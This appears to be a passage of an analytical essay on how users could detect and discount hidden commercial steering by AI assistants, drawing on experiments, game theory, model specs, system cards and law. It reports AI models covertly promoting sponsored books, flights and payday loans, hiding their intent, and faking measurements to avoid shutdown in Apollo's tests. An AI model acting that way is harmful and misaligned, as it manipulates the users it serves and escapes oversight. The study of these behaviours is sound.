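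When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, it became less persuasive. It wrote descriptions of more similar length, as instructed, and tied sponsored books to readers' tastes less often. The share of readers who noticed bias fell to 14.6%, statistically indistinguishable from neutral chat, but the share of sponsored choices was still 13.8 points higher. A company worried about being caught could therefore hide its steering from most readers and still keep some of its influence.

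*LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that the 179 participants in a study by Tang and colleagues often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in chatbot replies, and sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed advertising.

### A book or a dollar

After choosing, readers could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Salvi and colleagues then told them about the sponsored books and let them decide again.

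| Version | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it afterwards | Initial keepers who switched to the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 8% |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% | 11% |
| Persuasive chat | 37.6% | 32.4% | 17% |
| With warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | 15% |
| Hidden intent | 38.2% | 33.0% | 16% |

Readers kept their books at similar rates in every version before the debriefing. Afterwards, the rate fell by about five points in the three persuasive versions, by about three in neutral chat, and by a statistically insignificant amount in search. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion had genuinely convinced readers, since most who had kept their books still wanted them after learning how the chatbot had steered them.

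The evidence for conviction is weaker than it appears. More than 60% of readers in every version preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Readers who reconsidered could only choose between their book and the dollar. Someone who wished she had picked a different title, but still thought hers was worth more than a dollar, would have kept it. The researchers would have had to let readers choose again from the whole list to find out whether the steering had led them away from a book they would have preferred.

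Still, nothing suggests that the persuaded readers ended up with books they disliked. They were about as confident as other readers that their book was a good fit, and about as likely to say they would read it. Discounting a strategic sender's advice badly does little harm when all the options are good.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people rated four options before and after talking to an AI system. People who talked to systems with hidden objectives moved towards harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Giving a system established manipulation strategies as well did not increase the harm. One possible reason is that a model with an objective finds effective tactics by itself, as the models in the book experiment did, but the trial was also small enough that it could have missed a modest difference.

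### Knowing that it is an AI and knowing what it is trying to achieve

Everyone who used the persuasive chatbot knew it was an AI system, but few realised it was promoting particular books. An "AI-generated" label discloses the use of AI but not the promotion.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested authorship labels on AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a person had, and some saw no label. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

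If people respond the same way to a message after learning that an AI wrote it, they are not necessarily failing to discount it. Authorship matters to a Bayesian only if it changes how probable the message is in each state of the world. Learning that an AI wrote the message doesn't tell her who wanted it written, why, or what they left out. If she expects a human campaigner to be as selective as the AI, the label gives her no reason to change her response.

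Experimenters can test more directly whether people know an AI system's objective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a study in which people take advice from a manipulative chatbot, with or without on-screen notes that point out its tactics. Participants say in their own words what they think the chatbot was trying to achieve before the researchers reveal its hidden incentive and ask them to evaluate the advice again. This separates people who never identified the objective from those who identified it but didn't use it.

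People may also notice a tactic and go along with it anyway, as choosers in the lottery experiments did when their adviser was watching. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that measures noticing and compliance separately. Participants see 28 chatbot messages, 10 of which contain scripted manipulation. They can flag any message that seems manipulative, and the researchers record whether they choose the option the message favours.

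### Trusted advice that didn't change donations

People can trust an AI adviser without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those who talked to ChatGPT knew it was an AI.

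Participants rated the AI adviser as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, with differences of more than 0.9 standard deviations. But their donations did not differ significantly.

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90–29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50–32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20–34.50 |

So a high trust rating doesn't show that advice will change what people do. But the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. The published test statistics imply that talking to the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

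The study also doesn't show that people resist steering, because nobody had told the AI to steer them. When advisers suggested an amount, the averages were nearly the same for humans (£35.90) and the AI (£36.70). The AI also explicitly or implicitly affirmed the participant's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that mostly agrees with people has little chance to change their minds. When the researchers asked the same model outside the conversations how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

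The more participants thought their adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they found it, whether it was a person or an AI (correlations of about −0.4). If agreement lowers people's suspicion, a chatbot selling a product could agree with most of what a user says and steer her only on the choice that matters to its operator. Maier, Wong and colleagues did not test this, and the correlation could also arise because people dislike advisers who disagree with them.

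### A second opinion from another AI

A user who distrusts one assistant can consult another. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who expects this. The user in the model takes a weighted average of her prior and the advice she receives, treating each recommendation as an honest but imprecise estimate without trying to work out the adviser's strategy.

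Suppose a user's prior estimate of a quantity is 100 and an adviser wants her to end up at 110. If she gives his advice the same weight as her prior, he recommends 120. Now suppose there is an even chance that she will also consult a personal AI, which he knows will estimate 100, and that she gives it equal weight too. The adviser's best recommendation rises to about 123. She then ends up at 107.7 if she consults the AI and 111.5 if she doesn't. Checking therefore protects the users who check, but the adviser's response makes things slightly worse for those who don't.

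The adviser in Liu and Sinchaisri's work may be trying to steer people toward the truth. In their online experiment, 69 people made forecasts about city management with advice from several sources, including a personal AI. In some rounds, the researchers skewed another source's advice to offset the personal AI's known error. Final forecasts were more accurate on average than with unskewed advice, though some error remained. So participants didn't undo the skew, which helped them here but would have hurt them if the adviser had been steering them toward a wrong answer. When consulting the personal AI took an extra step, some participants never tried to consult it, and others tried but failed.

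### Asking for a neutral table

Users can also ask an assistant to present information differently. *LLMAdBench* reports that participants in Tang and colleagues' study tended to manage advertising by making requests in the conversation rather than using a disclosure screen. Maier, Sopa and colleagues tested how well such requests work, but they used simulated users, so their experiment measures how models behave rather than how people do.

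Wu and colleagues tested 23 models and found that most recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price of the alternative. In their test, the system prompt makes the model a travel-booking assistant for a site with sponsoring airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai and can choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700 on a similar schedule. Maier, Sopa and colleagues ran this test on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and added one short request to the user's message.

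| Request added to the user's message | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

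The request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations more than the best system prompt instruction the researchers tried. That instruction, which told GPT-4o to serve the customer's interests, lowered the rate only from 45% to 26%. The 46.9% baseline is uncertain because it depended on which model classified the replies (it was 65% and 71% with other classifiers), but the rate with the table was below 2% with every classifier.

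A user who makes this request doesn't need to know how biased the assistant is, because she is changing its behavior rather than correcting for it afterwards. She can also ask routinely, even when nothing seems wrong, which matters because so few readers in the book experiment became suspicious.

Part of the effect may come from the instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which was in the same request as the table and was nearly as effective by itself on the open models. A table might also work less well in the book experiment, because price is easy to compare but no column shows which novel a reader will enjoy. The prompts in that experiment were also stronger. They told the model to persuade strongly and to refuse requests to ignore its instructions, while those in the flight test only hinted that it should favour sponsors.

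The flight tests also show how hard it would be to calculate the right discount. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues varied the site's commission from 1% to 20% in tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points. When they raised the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000, the rate rose from 10–15% to about 90%. A user who, like Crawford and Sobel's client, scaled her scepticism to the commission would be relying on something that barely affected the advice.

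In another test, the system prompt told the model to promote three payday lenders, and the user was in financial distress. The ten open models promoted such loans in 95.8% of replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any reply that named a sponsor or used a phrase such as "payday loan", so some of these replies may have been warnings. They estimate that fewer than 2% were, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to be sure. They didn't try the table request here. A neutral comparison of three payday lenders would not give this user a better option, whereas the list in the flight test always included one.

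## Whether users could know an AI system's signalling policy

A traveller comparing flights can avoid an AI assistant's biased recommendation by asking for a neutral table of the options, but someone choosing a novel or a medical treatment can't. To discount the advice by the right amount, she would need to know the assistant's signalling policy, which is how often it would have given the same advice if another option had been better for her.

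### What fixes the policy

The policy starts with the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how probable each reply is. The developer holds the weights but can't work out the policy by inspecting them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why its models don't always behave as intended. Training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, it can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere. So even the developer has to sample replies and count how often each behaviour occurs. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model) describes estimating rates of unsafe behaviour on conversations that resembled real traffic.

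Both OpenAI and a company that builds a product on its model can give the model hidden instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, says that users may not be aware of either set of instructions, and that the company that built the product may not be aware of OpenAI's. A travel site that tells its assistant to favour sponsors may therefore not know all of the assistant's instructions.

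An assistant that searches the web or calls outside tools also takes in text from third parties, some of whom pay for placement. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures tool servers that serve advertisements to AI agents. OpenAI's models are supposed to ignore instructions in third-party text by default, but a flattering product description can influence a recommendation without containing any instructions.

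With personalisation, two users can face different policies on the same day, as richer and poorer users did in the flight tests. Updates also change the policy for everyone.

| What shapes the policy | What the user can observe | What the company that built the product can observe | What the company that trained the model can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only replies | Only replies, unless the weights are public | The weights, but it must sample replies to learn their effect |
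| Hidden instructions | Usually nothing | Its own, but not always the trainer's | Its own, and the builder's if it runs the model |
| Retrieved or paid content | What the reply cites | The text, but not always who paid for it | The same, if it runs the model |
| Personalisation | Some settings | Its own records | What the builder passes on |
| Updates | Announcements | Announcements and its own tests | The changes, but not all their effects |

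### Why watching messages is not enough

Suppose a user could see every message an assistant sends to anybody, but not the truth behind the messages. In the courtroom, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge has counted that the prosecutor says "guilty" in 60% of cases. If he accuses a share *a* of the guilty, her belief after "guilty" should be

P(guilty | "guilty") = 0.3 × a / 0.6 = a / 2

She knows the 0.3 and the 0.6, but *a* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the correct belief could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

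| Guilty defendants he accuses | Innocent defendants he accuses | Correct belief after "guilty" | Correct belief after "innocent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 51% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0% | 86% | 0 | 0.75 |

All four policies produce "guilty" 60% of the time, so more counting won't distinguish them. A judge who underestimated the rate of false accusation could discover her mistake by counting, but only because she was sure that the prosecutor accused everyone who was guilty.

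*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) shows when a sender would secretly break a promised signalling policy if receivers see only how often each message is sent. A dealer has 100 used cars, of which 30 are good, and promises to pass all the good ones and 3/7 of the bad ones. Buyers see only that 60 cars pass and 40 fail. They buy every car that passes, since half of those should be good. The dealer earns 2 from any car he sells, 1 from a good car he keeps and nothing from a bad car he keeps. He earns 120 if he honours his promise. If he secretly fails the 30 good cars and passes 30 more bad ones, he still sells 60 cars and keeps the good ones, so he earns 150. Buyers who foresee this won't buy at all.

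A school that grades its students for employers faces the same numbers but gains more from placing a good student than a weak one. It would lose by swapping their grades, so employers can trust the grades if they can see how many of each it gives. The prosecutor gains the same from every conviction, so he would neither gain nor lose by tampering. Lin and Liu prove that for a sender like the prosecutor, letting receivers see how often each message is sent can replace full commitment.

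An assistant whose operator earns a flat commission on everything resembles the prosecutor, while one whose operator earns more on worse products resembles the car dealer. The user would need to know which kind she is using. She would also need to know how often it makes each recommendation across all users, but she normally sees only her own conversations.

### What checking would take

Someone who knows which products are sponsored can at least test whether an assistant recommends them more often than chance. Depending on the chatbot, 26.8%, 40.7% or 61.2% of readers in the book experiment chose a sponsored book, compared with 20% by chance. Suppose that an assistant recommended sponsored products at one of these rates, *p₁*, and that a tester wanted to tell it from the chance rate, *p₀* = 0.2. If she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,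 the number of recommendations she needs is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

| Share of recommendations that are sponsored | Recommendations needed |
|---|---|
| 26.8% | About 290 |
| 40.7% | About 34 |
| 61.2% | About 9 |

Heavy steering is therefore easy to detect. Chance alone would produce five or more sponsored recommendations out of nine only about 2% of the time. But someone who shops with the assistant once a week would need more than five years to detect the mildest bias in the table.

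An AI system's signalling policy won't stay fixed long enough for a user to learn it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list at least five changes to how ChatGPT's Instant models reply between January 22 and May 28, 2026. In that time, a weekly shopper would collect fewer than 20 recommendations. Professional testers have the same problem. Wu and colleagues' results implied that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time, but Maier and colleagues later measured 45%. Maier and colleagues call GPT-4o a "moving target" because the name covers several versions of the model.

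The tester also has to be able to see the sponsorship. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, the user asked to book the airline that was not a sponsor. The ten open models brought up a sponsored alternative in 42% of replies and failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in 72% of those replies.

A high rate of sponsored recommendations wouldn't prove steering. If better companies advertise more, an honest assistant will recommend sponsored products more often than chance. To separate steering from quality, a tester would have to change which products are sponsored and keep everything else the same. Salvi and colleagues could do this because they assigned sponsorship at random, but a tester outside the company usually can't.

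She can still make 290 requests much faster than a shopper can, but small errors in her method can produce very wrong results. Maier and colleagues first got a sponsored rate of 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%, because they had not given the model that classified the replies enough space to produce a classification.

### Published specifications, prompts and advertising rules

If users can't work out the policy from messages, perhaps companies can tell them. OpenAI's Model Spec is one of the most detailed attempts. In it, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT's hidden system messages will never intentionally compromise its objectivity, and that it will optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI encourages companies that build their own products on its models to be equally transparent, but doesn't require it.

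OpenAI also says that the Spec is partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and that it describes the model, not the whole product. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models comply with it. GPT-4o complied in 72% of tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The tests use 596 short prompts to cover 225 points in the Spec, and another OpenAI model grades the replies. That is fewer than three prompts per point on average, and a model that broke a rule half the time would still pass three prompts in a row one time in eight. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

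To apply Bayes' rule, a user would have to know how often the assistant recommends A when B is better. She can't work that out from any of these percentages, because they are overall compliance rates.

Anthropic and xAI have published their chatbots' system prompts. A system prompt can reveal a motive. Anyone who read the one in the book experiment would have learned which books the chatbot was there to promote. But a prompt doesn't determine the signalling policy, because models respond differently to the same instructions. Given the same hints to favour sponsors, the least compliant model tested by Maier and colleagues recommended the sponsored flight in 17% of trials and the most compliant in 81%.

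Advertising rules are narrower. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, ads do not influence answers, and the company always labels them. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's promise not to accept money to influence an answer. If OpenAI keeps this promise, users can discount the ads without discounting the answers.

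Sceptics doubt that the rule will stay the same when the company has an incentive to change it. Reece (2026), in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, argues that a company that earns money from ads will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the coloured background of Google's ads eventually faded to white.

The rule is partly testable because users of the free version can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages. A tester could compare how often answers mention advertisers' products in accounts with and without ads. By the same standards as before, she would need about 610 conversations in each group to distinguish a mention rate of 26.8% from one of 20%. She would miss any bias towards advertisers' products that affected both groups equally.

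In some documented cases, an AI system's behaviour departed from the stated policy. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* cites OpenAI's account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to avoid sycophancy. In January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a question at its Extended setting, and restored the setting on February 4. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after it reported that someone had altered one without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Users could not have learned of any of these changes by reading the company's stated policy.

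### System cards and outside tests

System cards report behaviour instead of intentions, but they mostly cover behaviour that could be dangerous. The tested system may also differ from the one people use. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card use the model without the product's safeguards. That makes sense for a company checking the model itself, but users receive the output of the model and safeguards together. OpenAI also warns against comparing the card's scores with those in earlier cards, because the tests and graders change.

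*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues against drawing general conclusions about a model's alignment from its scores on mundane simulated tasks. The same caution applies to commercial advice, because a model that never misleads anyone in a safety test may still mention a sponsor's hotel first when a user asks where to stay.

Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter the model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports covert actions in 2.46% of tests for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In one kind of test, the model could falsify measurements to stop regulators from shutting down the organisation it worked for. These figures are slightly lower than those in OpenAI's system card because Apollo Research had adopted a stricter definition of a covert action. The rates help in comparing the two models, but a shopper can't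 infer from them how often either would mislead her, because the evaluators chose situations that would encourage deception.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, which OpenAI (2025) describes as the first exercise of its kind. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they also tested models and not the products that other companies build on them. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing commercial influence is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. A company would have to grant that access, or a law would have to require it.

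### What the law makes companies tell users

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A user who reads such a notice learns that they are talking to a machine, which the chatbot users in the book experiment already knew.

Other parts of the Act deal with motives and conduct. Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban might apply if an AI system manipulated someone into taking out a payday loan, but not if it manipulated them into buying a disappointing novel. The Act also requires companies that train general-purpose models to document what a model is designed to optimise for. Regulators can ask for this document, but users have no right to see it.

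The US Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. Its 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads consumers about its commercial nature. The statement is easiest to apply to an ad that is clearly separate from the content around it, such as a sponsored search result. It is harder to apply to an assistant that describes four unsponsored books so flatly that the sponsored fifth looks better, because the user can't tell where the advertising stops.

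| Source of information | What a user can learn from it |
|---|---|
| AI Act notice | That the speaker is a machine |
| Advertising label | That someone has paid for the labelled item |
| Advertising rules | Which motives the company says it has kept out of the answers |
| System prompt | Often a motive, but not how strongly the model acts on it |
| Behaviour specification | The policy that the company intends, in outline |
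| System card or outside test | How often a particular version did certain things in certain tests |

None of these gives the probability of a recommendation in each state of the world. System cards and outside tests come closest, because they report rates, and an auditor could design a test to measure steering. Laws can also help users without informing them, because a company that fears a fine may steer less, just as some advisers turned down conflicts of interest that they would have had to disclose.

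### Deciding without knowing the policy

A Bayesian who doesn't know the policy forms a prior over the possible policies. Suppose a judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty. She is sure that the prosecutor accuses all the guilty ones, and thinks it equally likely that he accuses 1/7 or 5/7 of the innocent ones. For the first defendant, only the average of 3/7 matters, so after an accusation she thinks there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty. She also updates her beliefs about the prosecutor. The more careful type would accuse 40% of defendants and the less careful type 80%, so she now thinks he is twice as likely to be the less careful type. If he accuses the next defendant too, she thinks there is a 45% chance that this defendant is guilty.

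She can learn this way only if she has ruled out most policies in advance. Suppose instead that she considers every combination of accusation rates equally likely, and then observes that the prosecutor says "guilty" in 60% of cases. The share of guilty defendants he accuses could be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of one-half, so her belief after "guilty" is 0.25. She now treats an accusation as slight evidence of innocence, and further messages won't change that. A prior over policies gives her a definite belief, but that belief can be badly wrong.

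The receiver could instead assume the worst. This is the right inference in Grossman's market, but when the sender can lie, it means ignoring him. The table shows how well three judges do if the prosecutor accuses all the guilty and some share of the innocent. The third judge acts on three accusations in seven, chosen at random.

| Correct verdicts per 100 | No innocent accused | 1/7 accused | 3/7 accused | All accused | Largest shortfall |
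|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acquits | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Convicts on every "guilty" | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Convicts on three in seven | 83 | 79 | 70 | 53 | 17 |

(The shortfall is the difference from a judge who knows the policy.)

A judge who always acquits is sure of 70 correct verdicts, but she misses another 30 she could have got right if the prosecutor is honest. A judge who partly trusts the prosecutor does less well than she could have if he is honest, and worse than the judge who always acquits if he is not, but she never gets more than 17 fewer verdicts right than she could have. The best approach depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone asking an AI system for a film recommendation loses little by trusting it, while someone asking about a drug might prefer to act only on claims she can check elsewhere.

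### Guarantees for users who are not sophisticated

Suppose a regulator required proof that an assistant never leaves a sophisticated user worse off, on average, than if she had ignored it. Every assistant would pass, because such a user can disregard any message that isn't worth following. The prosecutor who accuses everyone would also pass, although a credulous judge would convict every innocent defendant.

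A guarantee has to name the receivers it covers if it is to protect anyone else:

for every receiver type in the set R: average result with the assistant ≥ average result without it

Let R contain both the credulous judge and the sophisticated one. If the prosecutor accuses all the guilty and a share *b* of the innocent, the credulous judge is right in 100 − 70*b* of 100 cases. She does at least as well as a judge who hears nothing only if *b* is at most 3/7. The same limit protects anyone else who convicts whenever the prosecutor says "guilty", whatever error leads them to do it.

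The limit also depends on the stakes. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as convicting a guilty one is good, a judge should convict only when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. To protect a credulous judge with those stakes, the prosecutor could accuse at most 1 in 21 innocent people. An assistant might therefore need a much stricter standard for medicines than for novels.

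For numerical advice, R might include the users in Liu and Sinchaisri's model, who average an adviser's figure with their own estimate. The adviser can move them as far as he likes by naming a more extreme figure. But if his figure is never further from the truth than a user's own first estimate, no weighted average of the two will be either. This condition would also protect credulous users, and a regulator could test it on questions with known answers.

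No guarantee can cover everyone, because a contrarian who always does the opposite of what she hears is worst off with an honest sender. Someone has to decide which errors a guarantee should cover, preferably common ones that experimenters have measured. The FTC made this kind of choice in its 1983 policy statement on deception, which treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people understand it.

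### Could reputation or commitment be enough?

One reply is that users don't need to know the policy if the provider has good reasons to keep its promises. A large AI company has hundreds of millions of users and hopes to keep them for years. Users, journalists and competitors can pool what they find, so a scandal could cost the company far more than a few hidden commissions would earn. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) cites models in which a sender who cares about reputation does about as well, under some conditions, as one who can commit.

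But reputation can deter only behavior that people eventually discover. Users quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery because they could see it in their own conversations. A reader who enjoys a sponsored novel, however, never learns which book the assistant would otherwise have suggested. Reputation should therefore do more to prevent heavy steering, which shows up in a handful of recommendations, than mild steering, which takes hundreds to detect.

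Arieli and Stewart propose a different substitute, evidence that the sender can't fake. In their model, a company runs studies of its product in private and discloses only the results it likes. The regulator doesn't know how many studies there were. Suppose the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the regulator must be at least 75% sure that it's good to approve it. The company can always run one study, and after each study there is an even chance that it can run another. A good product always passes a study, and a bad one passes 20% of the time.

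A pass from a single study would raise the regulator's belief that the product is good to 1/1.2, or 0.83. But the company repeats the study as often as it can and shows one pass if it gets any, so it has a pass to show for a bad product 1/3 of the time. The regulator's belief should therefore be 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75, just enough for approval. The company does as well as if it had publicly committed to a policy. The regulator needs to know how likely extra studies are, but not how many there were in this case.

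In this example, however, the regulator does no better on average than if it had rejected every product. The same is true of the judge who faces the original prosecutor. A sender who relies on reputation or evidence instead of commitment can do as well as he would have with commitment, while the receiver gains nothing.

A partly reliable promise can still be useful. Suppose a prosecutor promises complete honesty but calls every defendant guilty whenever he breaks the promise. A judge who must be at least 50% sure of guilt to convict should convict when he says "guilty" if she thinks he keeps the promise in at least 57% of cases. If she must be 90% sure, he must keep it in at least 95%. How reliable a provider's promise needs to be therefore depends on what the assistant's user stands to lose.

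To verify a commitment fully, an auditor would have to check more than the model. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but it recommended the sponsored flight in 48% of Maier and colleagues' trials when the prompt hinted that it should. The auditor would have to confirm which weights, instructions, paid content and personal data the product uses, and check them again after each update. She would then have to measure how often the whole system recommends a worse option and publish the rate in a form people can use. Publishing the rate alone might not be enough, because receivers in several experiments knew the sender's exact rule and still drew the wrong conclusion.
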